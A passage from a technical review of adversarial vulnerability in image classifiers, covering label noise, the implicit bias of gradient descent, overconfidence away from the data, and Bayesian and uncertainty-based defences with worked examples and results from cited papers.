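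Nakkiran measured such an effect on images with 3,072 pixel values that were all close to +1 (white) or all close to −1 (black), with random variation of up to 0.1 per value. A linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly even when an attack changes each value by up to 0.9. Nakkiran flipped 10% of the labels and trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of them. Changing each pixel value by 0.01 then fooled the network on almost every test image. Sanyal and colleagues' theorem guarantees vulnerability here only to changes of 0.2, so memorising the wrong labels had made the network about twenty times as fragile as the theorem requires. After one epoch, before it had memorised those labels, the network was robust.

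*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves a related result for linear models with more parameters than training examples. Even if the true function is robust, the minimum-norm weights that fit noisy data exactly can predict well on clean inputs and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Real labelling mistakes are less damaging than these models suggest. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022), Paleka and Sanyal strengthen the theorem for uniformly random mistakes, but their experiments show that human mistakes do less harm than random ones at the same rate. This is probably because people mainly mislabel unusual or ambiguous images, which leaves most clusters without a wrong label.

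Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks failed to learn some of these mislabelled images and some unusual but correctly labelled ones, which may partly explain the networks' lower clean accuracy. Removing the wrong labels was not enough to make ordinary networks robust, but training on CIFAR-100 with subclasses instead of broad classes raised robust accuracy.

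Memorised noise is the data-based explanation that best fits the shuffled-label experiment. Shuffling the labels of ten equally common classes makes about 90% of them wrong, so the network could memorise them only by drawing boundaries between nearly identical digits. But the exponent was the same with the true labels, so any extra fragility from noise should change the size of the error, not the form of the curve.

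## Does training pick fragile solutions when robust ones exist?

Wrong labels and scarce data make robust learning harder, but a network can become fragile without either. A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the same labels in many different ways. Gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches only some of these solutions, even when they all have the same loss. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias and have mostly studied it as a reason why networks classify new inputs well. Several theorems show that it can also produce fragile networks on data for which a robust network exists. The question matters for photographs too, because the classes in common image datasets are far enough apart to allow a robust classifier.

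### Small weights, short distances

Most of these theorems are about two-layer networks, which have one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output N(x) whose sign gives the class, y = +1 or y = −1. They describe gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) had proved that once such a network fits all its training examples well enough, further training makes its weights grow without limit, while their direction settles at a candidate solution to this problem:

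minimise ‖θ‖² subject to y · N(x) ≥ 1 for every training example

θ is the list of all weights and biases. Training in effect minimizes the size of the weights while keeping every example's output at least 1 on the correct side. In a linear classifier without a bias, an example's distance to the boundary is its output divided by the length of the weight vector, so small weights keep examples far from the boundary. In a two-layer network, small weights can instead leave examples close to it.

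Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with d training inputs in d dimensions. Each input xⱼ has a single non-zero value, √d, in a position of its own, and half of the inputs belong to each class. Two networks with d hidden units both give every training input an output of exactly +1 or −1, as its label requires:

- Robust: N(x) = Σ yⱼ · ReLU(2xⱼ·x/d − 1)
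- Fragile: N(x) = Σ yⱼ · ReLU(xⱼ·x/d)

In the robust network, the bias of −1 keeps each unit switched off for every training input but one. An attacker has to move an input by √d/2 to switch on any other unit. The fragile network has no biases, so all the other units are at the threshold of switching on, and the attacker can raise every unit of the opposite class slightly at once. A change of length 2√2 is enough to turn an output of +1 into −1. For inputs with d = 3,072 values, like CIFAR-10 images, these lengths are 27.7 for the robust network and 2.8 for the fragile one. Yet the fragile network is the better solution to the minimisation problem because its weights and biases are smaller.

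The general theorem covers m training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another, with a fixed share in each class. Some networks can withstand changes of order √d to these inputs, but every network to which gradient flow can converge fails under a change of order √(d/m), whatever its width or starting weights. The harmful direction, the sum of the positive inputs minus the sum of the negative ones, is the same for all the inputs and all these networks, which fits the observation that adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

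The theorem applies only to training inputs, and only when there are fewer inputs than dimensions. Experiments by Vardi and colleagues suggest the second restriction is not essential. They trained networks on random points with random labels, using up to d^1.5 examples, or about 31,600 for d = 1,000. At least 92% of the examples ended up at or near the minimum output, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d reversed the labels of all of those. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. Because the labels were random, the networks could not have relied on non-robust features.

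### Averaging over clusters

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs and larger training sets. Its data form k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster belongs to one class, and the cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. A network with one hidden unit per cluster classifies almost all inputs correctly and withstands any change up to √d/8. Gradient flow reaches a network that is also accurate on new inputs, but a change of order √(d/k) makes it misclassify almost all of them.

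A small example shows where the factor of √k comes from. Suppose that class A has two clusters, centred at (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and class B has two, centred at (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). A network can separate the classes by combining the directions of the clusters on each side:

score = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

The score is 1 at the first centre and its gradient has length 2, so the boundary is 0.5 away. The attacker moves the input to (0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25), where the score is zero. A nearest-centre classifier would still choose A there, because 0.75 is larger than 0.25.

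With more clusters, the score at each centre stays at 1 while the gradient grows as √k:

| Clusters | Distance to the boundary, combined directions | Distance to the boundary, nearest centre |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

The combined score is sensitive to movement in the direction of every cluster, while the nearest-centre rule depends only on the closest centre of each class. Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example is accurate and robust on the same data. So the training set contains enough information to build a robust classifier, but gradient flow does not produce one.

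Frei and colleagues' theorem applies only when there are few clusters relative to the number of dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions, perpendicular centres and inputs about 1 away from their centres, it covers at most nine clusters, though they conjecture that the result extends to many more. Under the theorem's conditions, a linear classifier can also separate the classes, which is unlikely to be possible for photographs.

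In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) followed gradient descent from its starting point instead of analysing only its limit. They proved that when the starting weights are small, each hidden unit's weights soon point along the average of the cluster centres on that unit's side. The network then behaves like the combined score in the example. They call this feature averaging and consider it one of the main causes of fragility in deep networks. The proof fixes the output weights and requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, so ten clusters would require ten billion dimensions if the unstated constant were 1.

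### Finer labels and a different activation

If training causes fragility by merging clusters, labels that separate them should help, and Li, Pan and colleagues proved that they do in the same setting. When a network is trained to predict the cluster rather than just the class, each unit learns one cluster centre. Summing the cluster probabilities within each class then gives a classifier that withstands input changes of order √d, the best possible order.

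Li, Pan and colleagues also constructed a fragile network that fits the finer cluster labels almost perfectly, so these labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Gradient descent reaches the robust network instead, so its implicit bias can help or harm robustness depending on the labels.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the coarse labels and changed the activation. Their hidden units compute

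ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. For inputs of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ReLU's output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the weights, so a unit responds less to inputs that aren't aligned with its weights.

The change matters early in training, when the weights are still small and mostly turn rather than grow. Each unit turns towards a weighted sum of the inputs that activate it and belong to its class, and each input's weight is proportional to cos^(p−1). Suppose a unit points in the direction (0.8, 0.6), between two cluster centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1):

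- With p = 1, the pull is towards (1, 1), so the unit turns towards the average.
- With p = 2, the pull is towards (0.8, 0.6), so the unit does not turn.
- With p = 3, the pull is towards (0.64, 0.36), so the unit turns towards the nearer centre.

Min and Vidal conjectured that ordinary ReLU networks would therefore learn class averages and fail under changes slightly longer than 1/√k (with centres of length 1). Networks with p of at least 3 would learn the individual centres and withstand changes up to almost √2/2, or 0.71. Li, Pan and colleagues proved the ReLU prediction under slightly different conditions. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) then proved the prediction about individual centres for any p above 2. Training these networks without adversarial examples comes close to the optimum, because no classifier can withstand changes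 of 0.71 on these data with high accuracy.

The proof assumes that the clusters are very tight, exactly perpendicular and contain equal numbers of examples, that the loss is squared error, and that the starting weights are small and balanced between the layers. In practice, the exponent cannot be too large, because a large exponent makes the units' outputs and gradients vanish for almost every input.

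Some of the benefit appears outside these conditions. Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, using ordinary starting weights. Networks with a larger p were more robust to a self-tuning version of PGD, and those with p above 1 were also slightly more accurate on clean images than the ReLU network. But the hidden units did not learn individual digits, so the theorem doesn't explain this gain. Min and Vidal suggest that a larger p lets the hidden layer retain more distinct patterns within each class.

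### Cross-entropy and a tilted boundary

Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) argue in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* that the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is partly responsible. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Their argument concerns the last layer, a linear classifier that operates on the features computed by the earlier layers.

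Suppose this layer receives two features, with values (11, 1) for an example of one class and (9, 1) for an example of the other. The second feature is the same in both, so it says nothing about the class. The best boundary uses only the first feature:

| Score | Values at the two points | Sum of squared weights and bias | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − 10 | +1 and −1 | 101 | 1 |
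| x₁ − 5x₂ − 5 | +1 and −1 | 51 | 0.20 |

Gradient descent on cross-entropy converges to the direction in the lower row. It treats the bias as one more weight, so it splits the necessary offset of −10 between the bias and the useless feature. This reduces the sum of squared weights but tilts the boundary towards both points.

If the features share constant values Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on in some perpendicular directions, Nar and colleagues prove that

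distance to the boundary ≤ 1 / √(1/γ² + B² · ΣΔ²)

where γ is the largest distance that any linear boundary could achieve and B is the bias, with the scores scaled as in the table. In the example, γ is 1, B is −5 and the only shared value is 1, so the limit is 1/√26, or 0.20.

They argue that a poor distance becomes more likely as the features occupy fewer dimensions, because the features are then constant along more directions. This does not always follow, because B can shrink at the same time. If nine features were constant at 1, rather than just one feature, each would receive a weight of −1, the bias would also be −1, and the distance would rise to 0.32.

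The features that real networks learn do occupy few dimensions. Nar and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on a two-class CIFAR-10 task. Its last hidden layer had 84 units, but after training with momentum, their values lay in a two-dimensional subspace. With the Adam optimiser or batch normalisation, 20 dimensions captured almost all the variation. Later theory makes this less surprising. *Neural Collapse Under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) proves that gradient flow on certain separable data leads to neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point.

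This account concerns how far inputs are from the decision boundary, whereas the output-uncertainty explanation concerns the gaps between class scores. Both classifiers in the table produce the same scores, and therefore the same confidence, but the boundary of one is five times as far from the inputs. Vardi and colleagues' two networks also give identical outputs on the training data, but their boundaries lie at different distances from it.

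A greater distance in feature space does not guarantee one in pixel space. Nar and colleagues tried to correct the tilted last layer with differential training, which applies the loss to differences between features from opposite classes so that the bias cancels out. They proved that this yields the largest possible distance for a linear classifier. The same loss failed to produce large distances between the images and the boundary for a neural network, so the tilted last layer cannot be the whole cause. They suggest that the features could still change quickly with the pixels.

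A version with a squared-error loss did better. PGD could not find adversarial examples against classifiers trained with it for most images in the two-class CIFAR-10 task. But a failed PGD attack is weak evidence of robustness, as the tests of logit squeezing showed.

### Deeper networks

The theorem about small weights also applies to many ReLU networks with more layers, but the proofs that small weights lead to fragility do not. The evidence that implicit bias makes deep networks fragile is therefore experimental.

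Min and Vidal trained several networks on data with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. A four-layer ReLU network and a network with tanh activations were both fragile, while a two-layer network with p = 3 was almost as robust as possible. So extra depth did not make the ReLU network robust on the kind of data the theorems describe.

Li, Pan and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of real images, into two groups of five and retrained the final layers of a ResNet18 on its existing features. With two labels, the new weights aligned about equally with all five class averages in their group, whereas with ten labels each set of weights aligned mainly with one class. The two-label result resembles feature averaging, but the ResNet18 had already learned its features on CIFAR-10, so the experiment shows only what happens in the last layers.

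They also trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on these two groups of CIFAR-10 classes and on odd and even MNIST digits. Networks trained with all ten labels were more robust to ℓ2 PGD attacks on the two-group task than those trained with two labels. The CIFAR-100 result with subclasses is consistent with this. But ten labels are not enough to make a network robust, since ordinary ten-class CIFAR-10 networks lose all their accuracy under attacks of the usual size. Feature averaging could explain the remaining weakness if each class contains many unlabelled clusters, such as different breeds and poses, but these experiments do not test that.

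Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, attribute fragility to the way end-to-end training arranges the classes inside a network. Instead of training all layers together, they train one hidden layer at a time and then freeze it. Each layer minimises

|D_between / D_within − α| + β · cross-entropy

where D_between adds up the squared distances between examples of different classes, D_within does the same for examples of one class, and α is a chosen target for their ratio. A temporary classifier with fixed random weights supplies the cross-entropy term.

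They tested networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 images reduced to 28 by 28 grey pixels. Clean accuracy was similar to that of an ordinarily trained network. Accuracy fell more slowly under FGSM and random noise, and the deeper layers were the most robust. However, FGSM takes only one step, and tanh units have very small gradients when their inputs are large, which can mask the gradients FGSM relies on. The method also changes both the loss and the order in which the layers learn, so the experiment cannot show that the distance ratio caused the improvement.

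Ren and colleagues credit their networks' robustness partly to features that occupy few dimensions, whereas Nar and colleagues argue that such features contribute to vulnerability. Both can be right about their own networks, because the number of dimensions does not determine where the decision boundary lies or how quickly the features change with the image.

### What adversarial training changes

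Adversarial training makes the same deep network architecture far more robust on the same images, which is the clearest evidence that training matters. But it also lowers clean accuracy, so this case differs from the theorems, in which the robust and fragile solutions are equally accurate.

Recent theory isolates the change in simpler models. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study a linear classifier without a bias, under an ℓ∞ attack with budget c. The worst attack lowers the correct score by c times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training minimises the sum over the training examples of

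ln(1 + exp(−y · w·x + c · ‖w‖₁))

If some linear classifier can classify every training example correctly under attack, adversarial training with gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest Euclidean margin after the worst attack. Ordinary training instead converges to the direction with the largest margin on clean inputs. The proof for adversarial training holds for any constant step size, whereas an earlier proof required step sizes that shrink exponentially with the dimension.

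One of their datasets has two inputs, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both in the positive class, with a perturbation budget of 0.25. Ordinary training converges to weights proportional to (2, 1), which put the first input at an ℓ∞ distance of 1.25/3, or about 0.42, from the boundary. Adversarial training converges to (1, 0), which increases that distance to 0.5, the largest possible. Both classifiers label both clean inputs correctly. The attacker can reduce the first input's second value to zero, so the robust solution gives that value no weight.

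Adversarial training approaches its solution very slowly. On this dataset, the error in the direction after t steps shrinks like ln(ln t) / ln t, a ratio that is still 0.19 after a million steps. Feng and Paudice also prove that for any budget and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the adversarial loss remains well above its minimum. Large steps can speed up ordinary training, but there is no general guarantee that they speed up adversarial training.

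*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a model that classifies a new input by comparing it with labelled examples supplied with it. It proves that, for a two-layer version in which only part of the last layer is trained, gradient flow on the adversarial loss leads towards the most robust classifier possible for the data.

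For neural networks, Feng and Paudice provide experiments rather than a convergence proof. They measured the sharpness of the loss, meaning its curvature with respect to the weights. In ordinary training with a step size of η, sharpness rises and then hovers around 2/η. In adversarial training, it rises at first but then falls far below that level, across several architectures and datasets. The two kinds of training therefore follow different paths through weight space, but this sharpness does not measure how sensitive a network is to changes in its input.

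## Are networks too confident away from their data, and would better uncertainty estimates help?

Two networks can classify every training image the same way and still differ on inputs just outside the training data, where no labels constrain them. Cubuk and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to too much uncertainty between a network's top two classes. Other researchers argue the opposite, that networks are too confident on inputs unlike any in their training data.

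Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that high confidence is almost unavoidable for ReLU networks far enough from their training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into many regions and is linear within each one. An input that moves outwards in a straight line eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the logits normally grow in proportion to the distance travelled. In the two-pixel example, multiplying both pixel values by ten widens the gap tenfold, just as multiplying the weights did.

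*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that the extreme case does not apply to images, because their pixel values are bounded. But random noise within those bounds is still far from any photograph. Hein and colleagues therefore propose a method related to adversarial training. It searches near inputs from outside the data for the point where the network is most confident, and trains the network to be less confident there. This greatly reduced confidence away from the data and left test error about the same.

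### How large are the confident regions?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli turn overconfidence into a full explanation of adversarial examples. They study the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. An earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), had also examined the effective dimension of such regions. Salvatore and colleagues sample a region as follows:

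1. Draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 1.
2. Move the image along the gradient that raises the log-probability of the class.
3. Clip any pixel value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the confidence exceeds 90%, and keep the result.

They collected up to a million images per class and measured how many directions the images spread along. Their main measure is the participation ratio:

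participation ratio = (sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances)

The variances are taken along the sample's principal components. If 100 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 100. If one direction has a variance of 91 and nine others have a variance of 1 each, the ratio is only 1.2.

| Network | Values per image | Ratio, confident images | Ratio, natural images |
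|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet on CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10–11 |
| CLIP, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

A second measure, based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 dimensions for the CIFAR-10 network's confident images and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet the confidence threshold was 80%. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its representation with that of a text prompt, so its threshold was a similarity of 0.6. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague prompt, and white noise about 0.25. The images that CLIP confidently matched to "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise, and the region for a prompt of random letters had just as many dimensions.

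Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so networks confidently assign exponentially more images to each class than people would. A region that fills nearly all of the input space lies close to every image, including photographs of other classes.

### Dimension, size and distance

They make the last step precise with a toy model in which the confident region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. Its centre and the image to be attacked are both random points with values between 0 and 1, so the squared difference between them averages 1/6 in each direction. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions, and these contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers a length R of that:

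squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. Salvatore and colleagues drew half-axes between 6 and 30 to match the estimated volume of the ordinary network's region, which makes R about 19.3. The last row of the table uses a much smaller ellipsoid for comparison.

| Dimensions d, out of 3,072 | R | Squared distance from the formula |
|---|---|---|
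| 20 | 19.3 | 509 |
| 1,536 | 19.3 | 256 |
| 3,072 | 19.3 | 11 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 468 |

The third figure is too low because the formula replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. The simulated value was about 50. For comparison, two random images have a squared distance of 512, and an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3.0. So even a region with every dimension can lie well beyond the usual perturbation limit, and a small one is nearly as far away as another random image. In the model, adding dimensions brings a large region closer, but this doesn't show that dimension is what brings real confident regions within reach of an attack.

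The measurements have a related problem. Strictly, every confident region has all 3,072 dimensions, in robust and fragile networks alike, because confidence changes continuously and an image at 95% can move a little in any direction and stay above 90%. The participation ratio describes how evenly a sample spreads, which depends on the search used to collect it. That search starts from noise and stops at the first image above the threshold, so if it is short, the samples are still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the figure of 3,060 may be weak evidence about the region's shape. It does suggest a striking failure, which is that a short search from almost any noise image reaches high confidence in any class.

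Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, most of them from RobustBench. In networks with higher robust accuracy, the confident regions had lower participation ratios and were farther from the search's starting points. The squared distance from noise rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter and closely tracked those from noise. Even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of natural images. In a few of their lowest-dimensional regions, with ratios between 80 and 140, searches from noise produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. On ImageNet, robust networks also had lower ratios and more distant regions.

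These results are correlations. The networks differ in training, data and architecture, and none was trained specifically to change the dimension. Dimension and distance are also not independent measurements, since a longer search leaves more of the network's structure in the samples. The 90% threshold is also harder for some networks to reach than for others. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a confidence of 60–70%, while ordinary ones often exceed 95%. Multiplying a network's logits by a constant greater than 1 would enlarge its confident regions without moving any decision boundary.

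One network in the comparison fits the strong version of the claim poorly. Its robust accuracy was 43.2%, yet the ratios for its classes ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, almost as high as in the network with no robustness. A network can evidently become considerably more robust before the dimension of its confident regions falls close to that of natural images. Testing whether dimension is a cause would require training networks to reduce it directly and then attacking them.

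### Unsure at the boundary, sure on both sides

A network can have small logit gaps at test images and still be confident across vast regions elsewhere, if its outputs change quickly with the input. Cubuk and colleagues measured how often the top two logits nearly tie on real data, whereas Salvatore and colleagues looked at how easily an input far from the data reaches high confidence.

With two classes, 90% confidence corresponds to a logit gap of about 2.2, so moving from 90% confidence in one class to 90% in the other changes the gap by 4.4. In the earlier example of an image with 3,072 values, each changing the gap at a rate of 0.1, an attack can do this with an ℓ∞ change of 0.014, less than four steps on the 0–255 scale. All the inputs the network is unsure about lie in this thin strip between the two confident regions. The near-ties that Cubuk and colleagues counted are the test images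 in the middle of the strip.

Lower sensitivity would widen the strip. More test images would have small gaps, fewer inputs would receive high confidence, and attacks would need larger changes. Adversarially trained networks fit this pattern. The two diagnoses sound contradictory because one describes how sensitivity affects confidence at the boundary and the other describes how it affects confidence away from the boundary.

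### A Bayesian classifier with no adversarial examples

If misplaced confidence is the problem, a network that represented its own model uncertainty might avoid it. A Bayesian neural network replaces the single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, which favours weights that fit the training data. Its prediction is the average over many networks drawn from the posterior. Their disagreement measures model uncertainty:

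entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each network + model uncertainty

Suppose one network gives "cat" 99% and another gives "dog" 99%. Their average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of 0.69, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.06. The difference, 0.64, is the model uncertainty. If both networks had predicted 50–50, the average would have the same entropy, but the model uncertainty would be zero.

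Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that a Bayesian classifier satisfying two conditions cannot be fooled with high confidence. The first is that it gives probability 1 to the correct class for every training input and for every transformation of those inputs that preserves the label. The second is that its model uncertainty is high everywhere else. For two classes and a confidence threshold of 90%, the proof goes as follows:

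1. The output is continuous, so each training input has a ball around it in which the classifier stays correct with at least 90% confidence.
2. By the second condition, model uncertainty outside all these balls exceeds the entropy of a 90–10 prediction.
3. The entropy of the average prediction is at least as large as the model uncertainty, so confidence outside the balls is below 90%.
4. Every input is therefore either inside a ball, with the correct answer, or outside, with a low-confidence one.

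The first condition prevents the classifier from being safe simply by rejecting everything new. Gal and Smith illustrate it with two concentric spheres, each a separate class. A classifier whose output does not change under rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to cover both. Nobody can list all the transformations that preserve a photograph's label.

The second condition assumes much of what the theorem is meant to prove, and Gal and Smith say they have not proved that such a network exists. Their definition of an adversarial example is also narrower than the usual one. An attack that changes a confident "cat" prediction to "dog" with 80% confidence does not count, though it would lower the network's robust accuracy in any standard test. The balls can also be very small, so an attacker might still make the classifier reject ordinary images.

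The experiments approximated the ideal with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the most faithful known way to sample the posterior of a small network. On artificial digits, an iterated attack with a budget of 0.1 changed 14% of the HMC network's labels and 52% of an ordinary network's. With a budget of 0.2, it changed 32% and 97%. Random noise of the same size did nearly as much damage to the HMC network as the attack did. But the attack drew a new network for each gradient, so no step targeted the average prediction, and an attack that did might have done more damage.

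Monte Carlo dropout approximates the posterior with less computation by switching off random units at test time. Gal and Smith found "holes" in its uncertainty, places far from any training digit where the sampled networks all agreed. An attacker can find these holes without gradients by querying the network's confidence over a grid of generated images. Combining several dropout networks removed some of the holes.

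### Gradients that cancel on average

In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) consider a limit with unlimited data and very large networks, in which every network in the posterior fits the data perfectly. They also assume that the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, and that the prior (the distribution over weights before any data) favours no particular weights.

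1. The loss is zero everywhere on the surface, so its gradient has no component along the surface and can only point away from it.
2. For almost any network with such a gradient v at a given input, another network agrees with it on all the data but has the gradient −v.
3. The two networks fit the data equally well, so the posterior gives them equal weight and their gradients cancel.

Suppose all the data have x₂ = 0, and the posterior gives equal weight to two networks, with scores x₁ + 5x₂ and x₁ − 5x₂. Each network is more sensitive to x₂ than to x₁, but their average score is x₁, so the average gradient has no x₂ component. An attacker who follows that gradient will therefore leave x₂ unchanged, even though changing it would affect each network most.

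Carbone and colleagues point out that not every ensemble has this property. Networks trained on random resamples of the data differ mainly along the surface, so their gradients pointing away from it don't necessarily cancel. A follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), extended the result to infinitely wide Bayesian networks.

The theorem covers the slope at the data points. Even if the average slope is zero there, the answer may be wrong a short distance away, and the gradients need not cancel at the random point where PGD starts. Gradients near zero can also be a sign of gradient masking.

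### Breaking practical Bayesian networks

Carbone and colleagues supported the theory with experiments in which FGSM and PGD failed against Bayesian networks. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code and traced the apparent robustness to errors in the attacks. The code averaged the gradients of individual networks instead of taking the gradient for the average prediction. Very large logits caused numerical overflow and gradients of exactly zero. The code also applied softmax twice. With ten classes, the second softmax reduces a probability of 100% to 23%, which makes the loss a poor guide for the attacker.

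Feng and colleagues corrected these errors and repeated the attacks on MNIST. The table includes variational inference, which approximates the posterior with less computation than HMC.

| Posterior sampled with | Attack | Accuracy originally reported | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
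| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

They then trained their own networks with HMC and three approximate methods, and attacked the average of ten sampled networks at each of 40 PGD steps. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, the HMC network's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.6%, while an ordinary network's fell to 1.1%. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, networks trained with the three approximate methods had accuracies between 4.2% and 5.3%, and an ordinary ResNet-18 had 4.7%. Bayesian and ordinary networks did not differ significantly at smaller budgets either.

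Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theory in the infinite limit, but their results show that practical networks are far from that limit. Poor approximation of the posterior is probably not the whole reason for the failures, since HMC failed too, although HMC is practical only for networks with a few hundred thousand weights.

A Bayesian network that misclassifies attacked images could still be useful if its uncertainty revealed the attack. Feng and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that rejected every clean image first 12.5%. On CIFAR-10, all three approximate methods scored between 19% and 23% under PGD. Their uncertainty was therefore lower on attacked images than on clean ones,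 even though PGD was optimized only to change the label.

HMC did better, scoring 63% on MNIST under PGD and 60% after a second stage of the attack that lowered uncertainty directly. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the scores were 48% and 41%. More faithful inference may therefore help detection a little, but not enough to make it reliable.

A likely reason for the failure is that the sampled networks share weaknesses. Model uncertainty rises only where these networks disagree, but adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on the same data. If a perturbation leads most of the networks to the same wrong class, their average prediction is confident and wrong.

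### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

An attacker may also leave the predicted class alone and change only the uncertainty. Lowering it can stop a system from sending a medical scan it is unsure about to a doctor, and raising it on every scan can overload doctors with needless reviews. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues measure the "uncertainty span", the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that PGD can reach within the budget.

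The tests covered 23 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, with perturbation sizes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The average entropy span on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, or 15% to 40% of the maximum entropy for ten classes, excluding one network with suspected gradient masking. On ImageNet it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, or 20% to 33% of the maximum.

The direct comparison with an undefended network comes from image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. The average span was 2.64 out of a maximum of 3.04 for the undefended network, and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one. The two networks had different architectures, so training may not explain the whole difference.

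Ledda and colleagues explain the protection with a two-class model. If the true probability of a class is z and an attack can shift the network's output by β, the best output for adversarial training is

z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, this is 0.82, so the network is less confident and its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47. An attacker who wants high confidence then has to raise it further, while one who wants maximum uncertainty has to make the two classes equally likely, which is nearly the same task as changing the label. The second argument is stronger, because a less confident starting point does not by itself limit how far an attack can lower the entropy.

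Resistance to one kind of attack was only loosely related to resistance to the other. The network with the largest CIFAR-10 span had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, while the one with the smallest reliable span had 52.5%. When the first network used high entropy to detect photographs from ten classes it had never seen, its detection score (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.84 to 0.35 under attack. The scores of five other networks fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68.

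### Training CLIP to keep its uncertainty

Adversarial attacks can make CLIP more certain as well as wrong. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found that its uncertainty often fell on attacked images, even at a budget of 1/255. They propose to restore it by treating CLIP's similarity scores as evidence:

evidence for a class = exp((similarity + 1) / 0.07)

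An even split of the evidence between classes indicates label uncertainty, and a low total indicates model uncertainty. Softmax discards the total, so similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 give the same probabilities as 0.10 and 0.05, even though they represent about 17 times as much evidence.

But the total is a weak substitute for disagreement among networks. Based on the similarities Salvatore and colleagues report, a typical photograph has only about twice as much evidence for a vague prompt as white noise. The total is also an output of a single network, which an attacker can manipulate.

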